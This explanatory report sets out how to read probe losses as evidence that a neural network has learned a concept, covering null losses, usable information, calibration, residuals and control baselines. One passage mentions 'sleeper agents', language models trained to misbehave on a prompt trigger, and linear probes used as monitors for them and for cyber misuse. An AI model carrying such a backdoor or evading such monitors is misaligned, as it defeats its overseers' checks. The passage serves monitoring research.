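# How to read probe and decoder losses as evidence that a neural network has learned a concept

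## What a probe loss measures and what it is taken to show

Researchers use probing to find out which properties of an input they can recover from a neural network's internal activity. They train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict a property from numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. The probe's loss is its average error on examples outside its training data. When the loss is low, researchers often conclude that the network has learned the concept. They have probed language models for grammar, image classifiers for object categories, robot controllers for progress through a task, and commercial chatbots for signs that a user is preparing a cyberattack.

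A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to adjustable settings called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the list a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one such list for every token. Training a network means adjusting its weights. A frozen network has weights that the researcher holds fixed, so probing cannot alter it.

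*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Probing studies represent a concept as a set of inputs, each with a label that is treated as the right answer. The probe learns the concept only from these labels, including any mistakes or accidental patterns in them.

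### One probing run

Suppose the network is a language model and the concept is "the subject of this sentence is plural". The researcher collects sentences and labels each one 1 if its subject is plural or 0 if it is singular. In other studies, the labels come from a formula or another model. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) probed a robot controller for the fraction of a task remaining, and computed each label as 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps in the recording. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label over a million stretches of conversation as harmful or safe.

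The next step is to split the data into three sets: one to train the probe, one (the validation set) to choose among probes and settings, and one to test the final choice. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put each prompt in only one set. They also drew all their test sets from different distributions than the training and validation data, because the inputs to a deployed probe will differ in this way anyway.

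The researcher then runs every sentence through the frozen network and stores the activations at a chosen layer. This gives one vector per token, but the probe needs to make one prediction per sentence, so researchers commonly keep only the last token's vector or average over all tokens. They then fit the probe to the stored vectors and their labels as they would fit any model to a dataset, without using the network again.

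The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the vector h by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s = w·h + b. For a yes-or-no concept, the function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the loss on the training set. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without changing it. They also noted that fitting a linear probe with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so a poor starting point cannot leave training stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Probes with hidden layers lack this guarantee. Kramár and colleagues found that results varied so much with the random starting point that it was worth training many probes and keeping the best.

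At the end the researcher computes the average loss on the test set. That average is the number a paper reports.

### The two loss functions

For concepts with a fixed set of answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy. On a single example it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. Four sentences show how it behaves:

| Sentence | Correct answer | Probe's probability of "plural" | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
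|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark. | plural | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| The child sleeps. | singular | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| The keys are here. | plural | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| The man with the children waves. | singular | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.204 |

The average loss is 2.043 / 4 = 0.511. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four sentences correctly, and the one it gets wrong accounts for more than half of the total loss. Cross-entropy therefore reflects how confident the probe was, which accuracy does not measure, and a few confident mistakes can make up most of the loss.

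For concepts that are quantities, the usual loss is mean squared error. For example, a probe might predict the fraction of a robot's task that remains. If the true values at three moments are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the probe predicts 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the errors are −0.1, 0 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01, 0 and 0.04, and the mean squared error is 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017. Its square root, about 0.13, is in the same units as the label, so it can be read as a typical error of 13% of the task.

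A probe loss measures how well one kind of probe, trained on one dataset, can extract the labels from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the categories it was built to recognise, and the probes' error rate fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. Yet each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so it cannot contain more information about the image than the network received. The error fell because the later layers put that information into a form that a linear classifier can use. To illustrate the difference, Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could quickly recognise a lion from them.

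### Why the loss is only a proxy

People can check a thermometer against melting ice, but they can't check a probe loss the same way, because there is no independent measure of whether a network has learned a concept.

Harding (2023) observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that researchers can follow exactly what the later layers do with every activation, yet this complete low-level account reveals very little about how the network handles properties such as "plural" or "noun". So researchers measure the error of a second model, such as a probe, and report it in place of what they want to know. In this report, "proxy loss" means a number used in this way.

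A probe's loss can be misleadingly low or misleadingly high. A flexible probe may compute the concept from other information in the activations, and so reach a low loss even though the network never computed the concept. A linear probe may fail because the activations encode the information nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites this second case when it warns against treating a probe's failure as proof that the information is absent.

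Researchers took some years to recognize the limits of probe scores. Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015, and Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to image networks a year later. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers found that probes could predict many properties from activations, from parts of speech to sentence length. Doubts about method followed, and Belinkov (2022) collected them in *Probing Classifiers*, the review that most later work cites. Belinkov gives the example of a study that reports a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. He argues that the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network and its training data, so it means little without baselines, a reasoned choice of probe, and some way to tell correlation from cause. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)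 advises using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a concept. In the same period, probes also came into use for monitoring working AI systems, where it matters less what the network "really" represents.

### Four claims that a low loss may stand for

Much of the confusion in this literature arises because people use the sentence "the network represents X" to make several different claims. Four of these should be kept separate, and each needs evidence that the weaker ones do not. The robot study by Bhardwaj and colleagues is a useful example because its experiments with several probes bear on all four claims for a single concept, progress through a task. The robot's controller, π0.5, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements.

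The weakest claim is that the labels can be predicted from the activations. The concept is then called decodable, meaning that a stated class of probes can predict it on unseen data. The test loss is direct evidence only about this claim, and it has to be compared with the loss of a guess made without the activations. Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained an R squared of 0.95 with a linear probe on an early layer, which is strong evidence of decodability because the probe's predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in the labels.

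The claim that training put the structure there is causal, so it has to be tested by running the same procedure on a network that lacks the training in question, either a randomised copy or an earlier stage of the same model. This comparison is needed because even random weights preserve much of a network's input. In an untrained digit classifier, Alain and Bengio saw the probes' test error drop from 8% to 2% across the layers. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared four models and could read progress from all of them, including the vision-language model that π0.5 builds on, which had seen no robot data. The three robot-trained models did much better than that one and about equally well among themselves, although one of the three had not yet been fine-tuned on the test tasks. They conclude that large-scale robot training establishes the signal, but "strengthens" would be safer because the signal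 was already readable before that training.

Neither of these claims rules out that the probe tracks a confound, something that merely accompanies the concept. In most short English sentences, the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a probe trained on them to predict whether the subject is singular or plural may learn the number of the nearest noun instead. Such a probe will get "The man with the children waves" wrong, because the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. The relevant evidence is therefore the probe's performance on inputs where the concept and the confound differ. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and left the images as they were. A robot halfway through moving a pear has made no progress with the apple, but the output of the probe with the 0.95 hardly changed, so it apparently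 depended on the scene and not on the instruction.

They then trained another probe at a deeper layer, this time including the mismatched instructions and labelling them as no progress. This probe did respond when the noun changed, but its R squared on ordinary data fell to 0.33. They attribute the drop to the crude label and to the deeper layer carrying less of the signal. It is still doubtful that this probe measures progress, because a probe that only detected mismatches between picture and instruction would pass the same test.

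The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that changing the concept's representation changes the output as the concept predicts. No loss on stored activations can establish this, because the network's output is not part of the calculation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in neuroscience. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. In artificial networks, the evidence comes from altering the activations and observing the output. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted π0.5's activations along the progress probe's direction by an amount corresponding to a fifth of the task. Probes on the later layers registered no change, and the robot's actions did not become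 more like those of a later moment. This is good evidence that π0.5 does not use this direction at this layer, but weaker evidence that it does not use progress at all, since a network may hold the same information in several places.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that in language models too, the features a probe weights most overlap only weakly with those that affect the model's behaviour. Removing features that only the probe relied on disturbed the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour.

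The four claims are ordered by ambition, but a more ambitious claim can be true when a less ambitious one is false. For instance, a trained layer could use structure that the random starting weights happened to supply, so the network would use the concept even though training did not put it there.

### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an inner state represents something, and Harding turns their answers into tests for language models. The tests apply to a pattern of activations, meaning all the vectors that a layer produces over the inputs of some task. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and a vector can misrepresent the property for a particular input.

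For activations to carry information about a label, Harding requires a successful probe, defined as one whose average cross-entropy on a test set is below some threshold. The information that activations h carry about a label Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected cross-entropy L is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L, and a low enough loss guarantees a minimum amount of information. Harding gives no figure for the threshold, and no single figure would work for every set of labels, because the guarantee depends on H(Z), which differs from one set to the next.

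Nobody knows how a model's later layers read the information in its earlier ones, so Harding's test of whether the model uses that information lets probes stand in for the later layers. An intervention should make every plausible successful probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about number brings the two to 50% each, the model was using it. If "was" instead replaces "is" as the most likely continuation, the intervention has damaged something else.

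Misrepresentation matters because explanations of a network should also cover its failures. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher alters the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable.

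Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and the tests as an ideal that experiments can only approximate, since nobody can try every plausible probe or preserve every other property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a different method of analysis. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting explanations less general, and treats the misrepresentation criterion as unnecessary. This dispute changes little about how to interpret a probe loss. On Harding's account, the loss can establish whether the information criterion is met, but not whether the other two are.

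### When decodability is enough

Many researchers need no more than that. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for example, treats probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claims. The case for stopping there is strongest when the probe is used as an alarm. Barez and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. If the detector flags the right inputs, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the model uses the direction the detector reads.

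Such alarms are attractive because the monitored model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds very little work, whereas checking each conversation with a second language model can double the cost. Google has deployed misuse probes on Gemini. The cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 parameters, and it caught 93.1% of harmful stretches of conversation, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with the alarm set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues did not work for steering the robot, but it was competitive with established methods at detecting when the robot had stalled.

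Using a probe as a monitor doesn't require showing that the network uses the concept, but it does require ruling out confounds. A probe that detects something merely correlated with harmful requests works only while the correlation holds, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones. The labels need the same scrutiny. Alfano and colleagues took theirs from a language model applying a written policy, and left a stretch of conversation unlabelled whenever that model's reasoning led to conflicting verdicts. The 93.1% is therefore the probe's rate of agreement with an automated judge on cases where the judge's verdicts did not conflict.

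## Putting the loss on a scale and examining the residual

A loss of 0.20 can come from a probe that predicts a concept well or from one that does worse than a guess made without the activations. Telling these apart requires the null loss, which is the loss of the best prediction that ignores the activations. That prediction is the mean of the labels for a quantity and the frequency of each class for a class label. The probe's loss divided by the null loss is the unexplained share, which is 0 for a perfect probe and 1 for a probe that only matches the null loss.

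### Squared error

With squared error, the null loss is the variance of the labels, and the unexplained share is

SS_res / SS_tot = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a label, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean label. R squared is 1 minus this ratio.

Suppose two studies probe a language model for the age of the person a text describes, and both report a mean squared error of 25, or a typical error of five years. One study used texts about people of all ages, from newborns to centenarians, whose ages had a standard deviation of 30 years. Its null loss is 30² = 900, so the unexplained share is 25/900 ≈ 0.03 and R squared is 0.97. The other used texts about people at a university, whose ages had a standard deviation of 6 years. Its null loss is 6² = 36, so the unexplained share is 25/36 ≈ 0.69 and R squared is 0.31. In the university study, guessing the average age every time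 gives a typical error of six years, so the probe improves on that guess by only one year.

R squared can mislead too, because it depends on the spread of the labels. If the university study added some newborns and centenarians, its R squared would rise even if the probe's typical error stayed at five years, so it helps to report the typical error as well. On unseen data, R squared can also fall below zero, which means the probe did worse than guessing the mean every time.

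### Cross-entropy and usable information

For a yes-or-no concept present in a fraction q of the examples, the null loss is the entropy of the labels, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is 0.693 nats when the concept is present in half of the examples and 0.056 when it is present in 1%. A probe with a loss of 0.20 would explain 71% of the null loss in the balanced case, but in the rare case its loss would be more than three times the null loss. The four-sentence example in the previous section had two plural and two singular subjects, so its null loss is also 0.693, and a probe with a loss of 0.511 explains only 26% of it.

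Subtracting the probe's loss from the null loss gives an estimate of what Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call predictive V-information, or usable information. V is the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f turns an input X, here the activations, into a probability for every possible label Y. It also has a prediction f[∅] for when it receives no input. The definitions are:

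- H_V(Y) = the lowest expected value of −log f[∅](Y) that any f in V achieves
- H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V achieves
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first quantity is the null loss, the second is the loss of the best probe in the class V, and their difference is the usable information. Xu and colleagues require V to include probes that ignore the input, which a linear probe does when its weights are zero. Usable information therefore cannot be negative, but an estimate from test data can be, because a probe fitted to a limited sample is rarely the best in its class.

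R squared belongs to the same framework. If V contains Gaussian predictions with a linear mean and a fixed variance of ½, then −log f equals the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so the usable information equals R squared times the variance of the labels.

Usable information differs from the mutual information in Harding's first criterion because it restricts predictors to a class V, while mutual information allows any predictor. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) takes mutual information as the goal of probing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may have high total information but low usable information. A statement about usable information is therefore incomplete unless it names the class of probes.

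### Why 92% accuracy can be a weak result

Suppose a paper reports that a linear probe detects a concept with 92% accuracy and a test loss of 0.20 nats, and the concept is present in 10% of the examples. The null loss is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.230 + 0.095 = 0.325 nats. The probe therefore explains 0.325 − 0.20 = 0.125 nats, or about 38% of the null loss, and leaves 62% unexplained.

Always answering "absent" would be 90% accurate, so the probe's 92% accuracy makes it look better than it is. In 1,000 examples, the probe makes 80 mistakes and the constant answer makes 100. This problem is worse for rarer concepts. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that calling every patient low-risk is 99% accurate when 1% of patients have the disease. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding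 Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, give this problem as a reason to prefer usable information, which is zero for an uninformative input whatever the class frequencies.

Accuracy can also miss information that a probe has picked up. Suppose a probe sorts the same examples into two groups. The concept is present in 45% of the first group, which contains one fifth of the examples, and in 1.25% of the second. If the probe outputs these probabilities, it never reaches the 0.5 cut-off, so it always predicts "absent" and is 90% accurate. Yet its loss is 0.191 nats, 41% below the null loss, because it separates out a group in which the concept is 36 times as common as in the other.

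Usable information and accuracy can also change at different times. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the models were trained for too long, usable information on the test set fell to its lowest point while accuracy had barely declined. The models assigned lower probability to the correct labels long before they started predicting the wrong ones.

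### Good ranking with a poor loss

Many probing papers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas cross-entropy also depends on their values.

The two-group probe has an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose it becomes overconfident and outputs 0.90 for the suspicious group instead of 0.45. The order of the examples is the same, so AUROC is still 0.89, but the loss rises from 0.191 to 0.317 and the probe now explains less than 3% of the null loss. The probe separates the examples as well as before, but it is miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities no longer match the observed frequencies.

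Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard decomposition that separates the two effects:

loss = null loss + calibration error − sharpness

Sharpness measures how far the true frequencies among examples with the same score differ from the overall frequency. Calibration error measures how far the scores differ from those true frequencies. In the overconfident example, a sharpness of 0.134 nats minus a calibration error of 0.125 leaves an improvement of only 0.009 nats.

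Berta and colleagues estimate the calibration part of the loss by fitting a simple correction to the scores on held-out examples and measuring how much the loss drops. A common correction for yes-or-no labels is Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one number and adds another before converting it to a probability. A positive multiplier leaves AUROC unchanged. A linear probe with a rescaled score is still a linear probe, so any loss that Platt scaling removes comes from a poor fit, not from a limit on the usable information. The loss after recalibration is therefore the better figure for a claim about decodability.

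The problem is common in real probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained linear probes on four language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. On textbook-style text, the average AUROC was 0.775. The paper measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequency. Over four writing styles, the average gap was 0.341, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. For one model, the most accurate cut-off was 0.64 on textbook prose, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text, so a cut-off chosen on one style would not have worked on another.

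Artificially balancing the training data is one avoidable cause of miscalibration. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data in which about 20% were. Training on equal numbers of malignant and benign cases left AUROC at 0.79 to 0.80 but made the predicted risks far too high. Shifting all scores by a constant largely repairs this error. If a probe is trained on data where 50% of examples contain the concept and used where 10% do, the correction is to subtract ln 9 ≈ 2.2 from its log-odds score, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.1.

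A low calibration error is not evidence that a probe has found information either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that a probe near chance level trivially has a low calibration error, because always predicting the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated.

### Where the residual comes from

The residual is the part of the labels that the probe fails to predict. It can have several causes, which support different conclusions about the network. Some labels may be wrong. The activations may lack the information needed to predict the labels, or they may contain it in a form that this probe cannot use. The probe may also have had too few examples to find good weights.

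Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, worked out a way to divide up a probe's error. They studied 169 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation and that mostly learned without labels. They trained linear probes to classify the images in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. By changing which images the probe trained on and which it had to classify, they could estimate four components without retraining the encoder. Here are the results for two encoders, in percentage points of classification error:

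| Component | Estimate | BEiT (ViT-B16) | DINO (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation: the architecture cannot do the task | Training error of the same architecture trained with labels | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Usability: a linear probe cannot extract the classes | Probe's training error, minus the error above | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| Probe generalization: the probe had too few labelled images | Error on images new to the probe but not to the encoder, minus the probe's training error | 10.5 | 21.4 |
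| Encoder generalization: the encoder had too few images | Error on images new to both, minus the error on images new to the probe only | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 57.2 | 25.8 |

More labelled images would do little to improve the BEiT probe, which misclassifies about 42% of its training images. The DINO probe fits its training images almost as well as a network trained with labels, and most of its error appears only on new images.

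The decomposition isolates only one of the four possible sources of a residual, the shortage of training examples, which it measures as probe generalization. Usability error combines missing information with information that the probe cannot reach. Label noise lies outside the four components, in the error that even the best possible predictor would make, which Dubois and colleagues assume to be zero in their main analysis. The estimates also need a large dataset, because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its training error is then near zero whether or not the activations contain the concept, so the method attributes nearly the whole residual to generalization. In addition, the probe's training data must be part of the encoder's, which is rarely true of language-model probes. Researchers can still borrow the idea and check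 the possible sources one at a time.

A test loss far above the training loss suggests that some of the residual comes from **too little training data**. The direct check is to train on more examples and see whether the test loss keeps falling.

Some of the remaining loss may reflect information that is in the vectors but that the probe can't extract. Training a more flexible probe on the same vectors tests for this. When Mishra and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, AUROC rose by only 0.037 on average, and they concluded that the signal is mostly linear. But the larger probe had to fit up to half a million weights to about 800 examples, so it might have missed a nonlinear signal for lack of data.

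Some of the remaining loss may reflect information that the activations do not contain. Failed probes alone cannot prove that the information is absent. The evidence is stronger when several kinds of probe, each trained on ample data, level off at the same loss while a model that reads the original input does better. Sometimes the network's design shows that the information is absent. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activations at one word cannot depend on later words, so a probe there can only predict what follows from the text so far.

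**Noisy labels.** The researcher can have people relabel a sample and measure how often they disagree with the original labels. Even modest noise keeps cross-entropy high. If 5% of labels were flipped at random, a probe that identified the concept perfectly would still have a loss of at least 0.199 nats, almost exactly the loss in the invented report. But that probe would agree with 95% of the labels, and the report's probe agrees with only 92%, so this kind of noise cannot be the full explanation.

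Sometimes the noise comes from how the researchers made the labels. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a language model starts to answer, how likely it is to solve a maths problem. Each label was the fraction of five attempts that succeeded. For a problem that the model solves half the time, this fraction has a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05, so a probe that predicted the true probability would still have a typical error of 0.22 against the labels.

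### Examining the residual

An average loss can hide a group of examples on which the probe fails. The simplest check is to compute the loss for each subgroup and compare it with that subgroup's own null loss. In the study by Paganelli and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of problems in English and 14.5% of the same problems in Swahili, which gives null losses of 0.597 and 0.414 nats. A probe loss of 0.45 nats would be clearly better than the null loss in English but worse than it in Swahili.

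Using one null loss for all the data can also make a probe look better than it is. Across the ten languages in the study, the overall success rate of 52.5% gives a null loss of 0.692, but the null losses for the individual languages average 0.637. A probe that recognised only the language of a problem would therefore seem to explain 8% of the null loss.

For their main results, Paganelli and colleagues trained a probe on English problems and tested it on the nine other languages, where it averaged an AUROC of 0.729 and a loss of 0.624. The separate null losses of those languages average about 0.642, so the probe reduced the loss by roughly 3%. Recalibration left AUROC unchanged and lowered the loss only to 0.614, because the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages and no single correction could fit them all. A probe trained on the same number of problems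 spread over all ten languages had only a slightly higher AUROC, 0.741, but its loss was 0.573, about 11% below the null loss.

Sorting examples by the size of their residual is useful for finding bad labels and systematic mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues score each example by how much the input helped:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the model trained without the input and g′ is the model trained with it. This score is called the pointwise V-information, and its average over a test set estimates the usable information. A negative score means that g gave the example's label a higher probability than g′ did. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled.

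Mishra and colleagues read their probe's eight most confident errors on one model in each of four writing styles. In 7 of the 32, the probe had rejected a correct answer that contained a negation. It gave one such answer, "Bromocriptine is not likely to be the causative agent", a probability of 0.000. This suggests that the probe partly responds to the word "not", but there are too few examples to establish it. Comparing the loss on all negated answers with the loss on all others would test the idea.

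The same comparison works for any variable the researcher suspects. Mishra and colleagues noticed that the language model used to rewrite their exam answers had made the correct ones slightly longer. A classifier using only word count reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers. On the original answers, where word count was almost useless at 0.52, a newly trained probe still reached 0.653. They fairly conclude that the signal is not a product of length, but 0.653 is well below the probe's 0.775 on the rewritten answers, so length may have contributed to the higher figure.

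When the concept is a quantity, plotting the residuals against a suspected variable should show no trend. The true label is a poor choice of variable, because any imperfect probe pulls its predictions towards the mean. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope of the residual against the true label equals the unexplained share of the variance. In the earlier university example, the probe would underestimate the age of someone six years older than average by about four years, even if nothing was wrong with the fit.

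### Whether any residual is small enough

No fixed threshold for the residual works, because a small residual can contain the cases that matter. The probe that learned the number of the nearest noun instead of the subject's is an example. If half of the sentences have plural subjects, and the subject and nearest noun differ in number in only 3% of all sentences, that probe could be 97% accurate and explain 81% of the null loss. The remaining 19% comes mostly from the sentences where the two nouns differ, which show that the probe learned the wrong concept. A probe that leaves 60% unexplained may be better evidence if its loss is close to the minimum that label noise allows and its errors follow no pattern.

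The acceptable residual therefore depends on the claim. A loss reliably below the null loss is enough to show that the activations contain some usable information about a concept. Showing that they encode the concept precisely requires a residual that label noise can account for. For a monitor, the acceptable residual depends on how serious its mistakes are. Mishra and colleagues consider an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 insufficient for safety monitoring of systems that patients use. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues show how to express a judgement about mistakes as a cut-off. For example, someone who acts on every predicted risk above 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each real case.

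## What to compare the loss with: controls and the choice of probe

A probe that beats the null loss has found something in the activations that helps predict the labels. This may be the concept, but the input's wording may also reveal the label, the probe may have memorised a label for each word, or the result may be luck. Any network with the same architecture might also have done as well, even untrained. A control tests one of these alternative explanations by repeating the procedure with the claimed structure removed. If the control reaches nearly the same loss, that explanation has not been ruled out, and the original loss is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept.

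The null loss is the simplest control. A loss below it shows only that the probe has learned more than how common each label is. Some studies build this comparison into their metric. For example, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracies on the two classes, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

### A probe on the raw input

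The text alone is often enough to predict the answer a probe is looking for. To measure how well it does so, a researcher can train a probe on a simple description of the text, such as counts of its words or of short strings of letters, without running the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) did this for four influential probing results and called the score of such a probe the floor.

In one of the four, Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on the language model Llama 2 to predict the coordinates of named places, and reached an R squared of 0.91 for places around the world. Garg's probe reached 0.61 from spelling alone. Spelling is a useful clue because a name that ends in "-ville", say, is unlikely to be in Japan. A fairer measure of the result is how much of the remaining distance the activations cover:

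share of headroom recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77

The ceiling is the highest R squared that any predictor could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. Garg assumes a ceiling of 1 here, so the calculation amounts to dividing the probe's loss by the text probe's loss instead of the null loss, and subtracting the result from 1.

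The claim about world geography passes this test, but the one about New York City does not. For places within the city, predictions from spelling alone scored 0.33, probably because many of the names contain a borough or a number. The probes on Llama 2 scored 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one, which is within the margin of error of the spelling score.

A comparison can also be inconclusive because the baseline accuracy is already high. Chen and others predicted a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversations reached 92 to 98%. Language models had written these conversations as role-play meant to reveal the attribute, so using the activations could improve accuracy very little. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the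 chatbot represents its users' attributes.

When a baseline scores too high for a probe to beat it by much, testing both on a different kind of data can reveal a difference. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a network's activations to tell true statements from false ones. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a text classifier was 97 to 99% accurate, so a probe's success on them is weak evidence that the network has learned the concept of truth. But when they trained both on those statements and tested them on whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly, the text classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, while the probe's was 97%.

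The ceiling matters when the input only partly reveals the label. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several studies, then probed them for a quantity that depends on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the networks had to infer. On data from a different distribution, the probe's R squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, the best possible R squared from the full input, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The network recovered 82% of the headroom on the new data, compared with 78% before, so the lower R squared doesn't show that the representation failed.

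For claims about context, the natural baseline is a probe on word embeddings, vectors that are the same for a word in every sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues used this baseline to measure how much the language model BERT helps a probe predict parts of speech. In English, the null loss was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText word embeddings reduced the loss to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT therefore explains 94% of the null loss, but most of that reduction is possible from the word alone, without its context. In six of the eleven languages tested, the BERT probe did no better than the embedding probe, or slightly worse.

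### Shuffled labels and permutation tests

A probe can look successful by luck, especially if the dataset is small and the researcher tries many layers and reports the best. To test for this, researchers shuffle the training labels among the examples and train the probe again. Shuffling keeps the class frequencies the same but makes the labels unrelated to the activations, so the probe should do no better than chance on unseen data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation in language models, the shuffled-label probe had an accuracy of 48.8% and an AUROC of 0.48, about what chance would give.

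One shuffled run does not show how widely chance results vary. A permutation test repeats the shuffle B times and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs with a loss at least as low as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 shuffled runs has a loss as low as the real one, p is 0.01. The test accounts for the choice of layer only if each shuffled run also selects its best layer, and that layer's loss is compared with the loss of the best layer in the real run. A small p-value does not measure the size of the effect. With enough data, a probe that reduces the null loss by only 1% will pass the test, and so will one that relies entirely on a confound.

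Shuffled labels also cannot be used to tell whether the real probe succeeded by memorising. If shuffling makes "dog" a noun in one training sentence and a preposition in the next, memorising a label for "dog" will not help on new sentences, so even a probe that memorises well will score at chance.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely to be drawn. Each word keeps its tag wherever it appears, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence.

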